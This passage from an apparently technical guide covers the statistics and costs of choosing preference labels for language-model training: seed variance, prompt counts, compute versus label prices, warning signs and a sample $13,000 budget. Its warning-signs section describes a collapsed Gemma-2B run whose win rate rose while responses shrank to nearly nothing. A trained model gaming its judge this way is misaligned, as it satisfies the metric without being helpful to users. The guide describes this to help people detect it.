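| Different prompts for each policy | 9,800 per arm | 4.4 points |
| Same prompts, one response each | 4,900 | 3.1 points |
| Same prompts, four responses each | 2,450 | 2.2 points |

Using four responses per prompt halves the number of prompts but doubles the number of judgements, so this design suits projects that are short of test prompts. Lowering the sampling temperature would also make the responses less varied, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour.

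These numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages. A test set should therefore contain only one prompt per source document, or the analysis should treat each document's prompts as a group. Wang's estimate of V comes largely from tests whose questions have right answers, so a project should measure V on its own win rates.

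### Why small gains disappear between runs

The prompt calculation treats the two policies as fixed, but training again with a different seed produces a different policy. In two of the settings in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the win rate under random sampling had a standard deviation of 0.029 across three seeds. The average of three such runs has a standard error of 0.029 / √3 = 0.017. If the win rate under selection varies as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.017 × √2, or about 0.024.

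A 2-point gain is smaller than that standard error. With three runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6.6 points on either side of the measured difference. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take about 33 runs per arm.

Adding test prompts does little to reduce this uncertainty. With 2,048 shared prompts, the standard error from the prompts is already 1.1 points, so the money is better spent on more runs.

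Benchmark scores can be steadier than win rates. Melikidze and colleagues averaged four benchmarks and found a standard deviation of 0.006 across five seeds. They treated differences of at least 0.008 as meaningful. Every run reused the same candidate responses and judge scores, so a project that generates new ones should expect more variation. Fixing the seed does not remove the noise, because small rounding differences in the computation made five runs with the same seed vary about as much as five with different seeds.

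Repeating the whole selection process requires new labels because each run generates and selects different responses. At 500 labels per run, 33 runs in each of the two arms would take 33,000 labels, costing $42,900 from people or about $340 from a language model at the synthetic helpfulness price used earlier. A small project can therefore afford enough simulated labels to test for small gains, but only enough human labels to test for large ones.

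### Weighing computation against labels

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, selection added 172 seconds to each cycle on an H200 processor. At $3 an hour, that costs 14 cents, about a ninth of the price of one human label.

Current rental prices are close to that assumption for the older H100 but higher for the H200. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the $2.74 price for October, along with a median advertised price of $3.53. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gave an H200 price of $4.56 an hour for September. At that rate, the extra time costs 22 cents.

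A cycle appears to cover a batch of 64 labels, which would make the extra cost a third of a cent per label. But the paper gives the times in seconds per query, so the 22 cents could apply to a single label. For each case, the table shows the share of labels that selection must save to cover the cost of the extra computation.

| Source of the label | Price | 22 cents per 64 labels | 22 cents per label |
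|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $1.30 | 0.3% | 14% |
| Language model, 32 votes | 1.02 cents | 25% | 96% |
| Language model, one vote | 0.03 cents | 92% | 99.9% |

High overhead counts against selection mainly where labels are cheap. Testing selection rules can cost far more than using one. Melikidze and colleagues' experiments used about 200,000 processor hours in total, which would cost around $550,000 at the October H100 price.

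### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is a win rate that rises while responses get shorter. In the collapsed Gemma-2B run from the previous section, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps, 59 after 200 and 4 after 300. At step 200, 10 of the 16 sampled responses were empty. Checking lengths every 100 steps would have revealed the problem long before training ended.

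The share of responses that stop mid-sentence is another signal that is easy to measure. Banerjee and colleagues found that whenever the win rate of a policy trained on synthetic data changed by more than a point between budgets, the share of unfinished responses moved in the opposite direction. They recommend a full evaluation when that share rises sharply, but do not treat a steady share as proof that training is safe. The signal fails for policies trained on human TL;DR summaries because those summaries often have no final full stop.

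A selected batch may also be mostly outliers. In ActiveUltraFeedback, infomax chose a disproportionate number of responses from small, old models. Melikidze and colleagues think this is because those models are erratic, which makes the quality of their responses hard to predict. A project can check for this by marking the 5% of prompts that are least like their neighbours. If they make up 30% of a selected batch, someone should read them before the project pays for labels.

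Labellers may also agree less often on selected pairs than on random ones. Suppose two labellers agree on 72% of random pairs but only 60% of selected pairs. By the earlier formula, a label is worth 0.44 on a random pair and 0.20 on a selected pair, so a selected pair would have to be more than twice as informative as a random one to make up for the extra noise.

### Spending $13,000

Suppose a project has $13,000 for human labels, enough for 10,000, and pays for computation separately. It could divide them as follows:

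| Stage | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, random arm: three runs of 500 | 1,500 | $1,950 |
| Pilot, selection arm: three runs of 500 | 1,500 | $1,950 |
| Second labels on 150 pilot pairs from each arm | 300 | $390 |
| Human comparison of the two arms' policies | 300 | $390 |
| First main round | 3,000 | $3,900 |
| Second main round | 3,000 | $3,900 |
| Final human evaluation | 400 | $520 |

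The project holds back 1,000 labels, or 10% of the budget, for evaluation. The pilot labels also go into the final training set, so the comparison requires few extra labels.

Before buying any labels, the team runs both arms with a simulated labeller to find bugs and bad settings. In the pilot, it buys each run's 500 labels in five rounds of 100, because a rule that uses implicit rewards cannot rank anything until the first update. An unrelated judge then compares each trained policy with the starting policy on 2,048 prompts kept out of the pool.

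Random sampling is the default, because its labels reflect the pool's mix of prompts and are easier to reuse with another model. The team uses selection in the first main round only if the pilot meets all of these conditions:

- The average win rate is at least 5 points higher with selection.
- People comparing the two arms' responses choose the selection arm's at least half the time.
- The average benchmark score is no more than 1 point lower with selection.
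- Labellers' agreement on selected pairs is no more than 10 points lower than on random pairs.

The team sets these limits before seeing any results. The last two are each about twice the standard error expected for a pilot of this size, based on the benchmark variation that Melikidze and colleagues measured.

With a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs, a rule with no true gain would meet the first condition about 2% of the time. A rule with a true gain of 5 points would meet it half the time, and one with a gain of 8 points about 90% of the time, so the pilot will miss some useful rules. The pilot may also be too small to improve either policy, since Banerjee's policies barely changed with 769 human helpfulness labels. In that case, it gives no evidence for selection, and the project continues with random sampling.

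If selection passes, the team uses it for 2,400 labels in the first main round and random sampling for the other 600. The team can then train one policy on the 600 random labels and another on 600 of the selected ones, which repeats the comparison on newer responses without buying more labels. In the second round, the team returns entirely to random sampling if selection no longer beats it, if agreement has fallen by more than 10 points, or if the responses have shrunk to half their original length. If the selected batch is full of outliers, the team returns to random sampling instead of paying to label that batch.

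For the final evaluation, people compare the finished policy with the starting policy on 400 of the prompts kept out of the pool. If the finished policy wins 70% of these comparisons, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65.5% to 74.5%.
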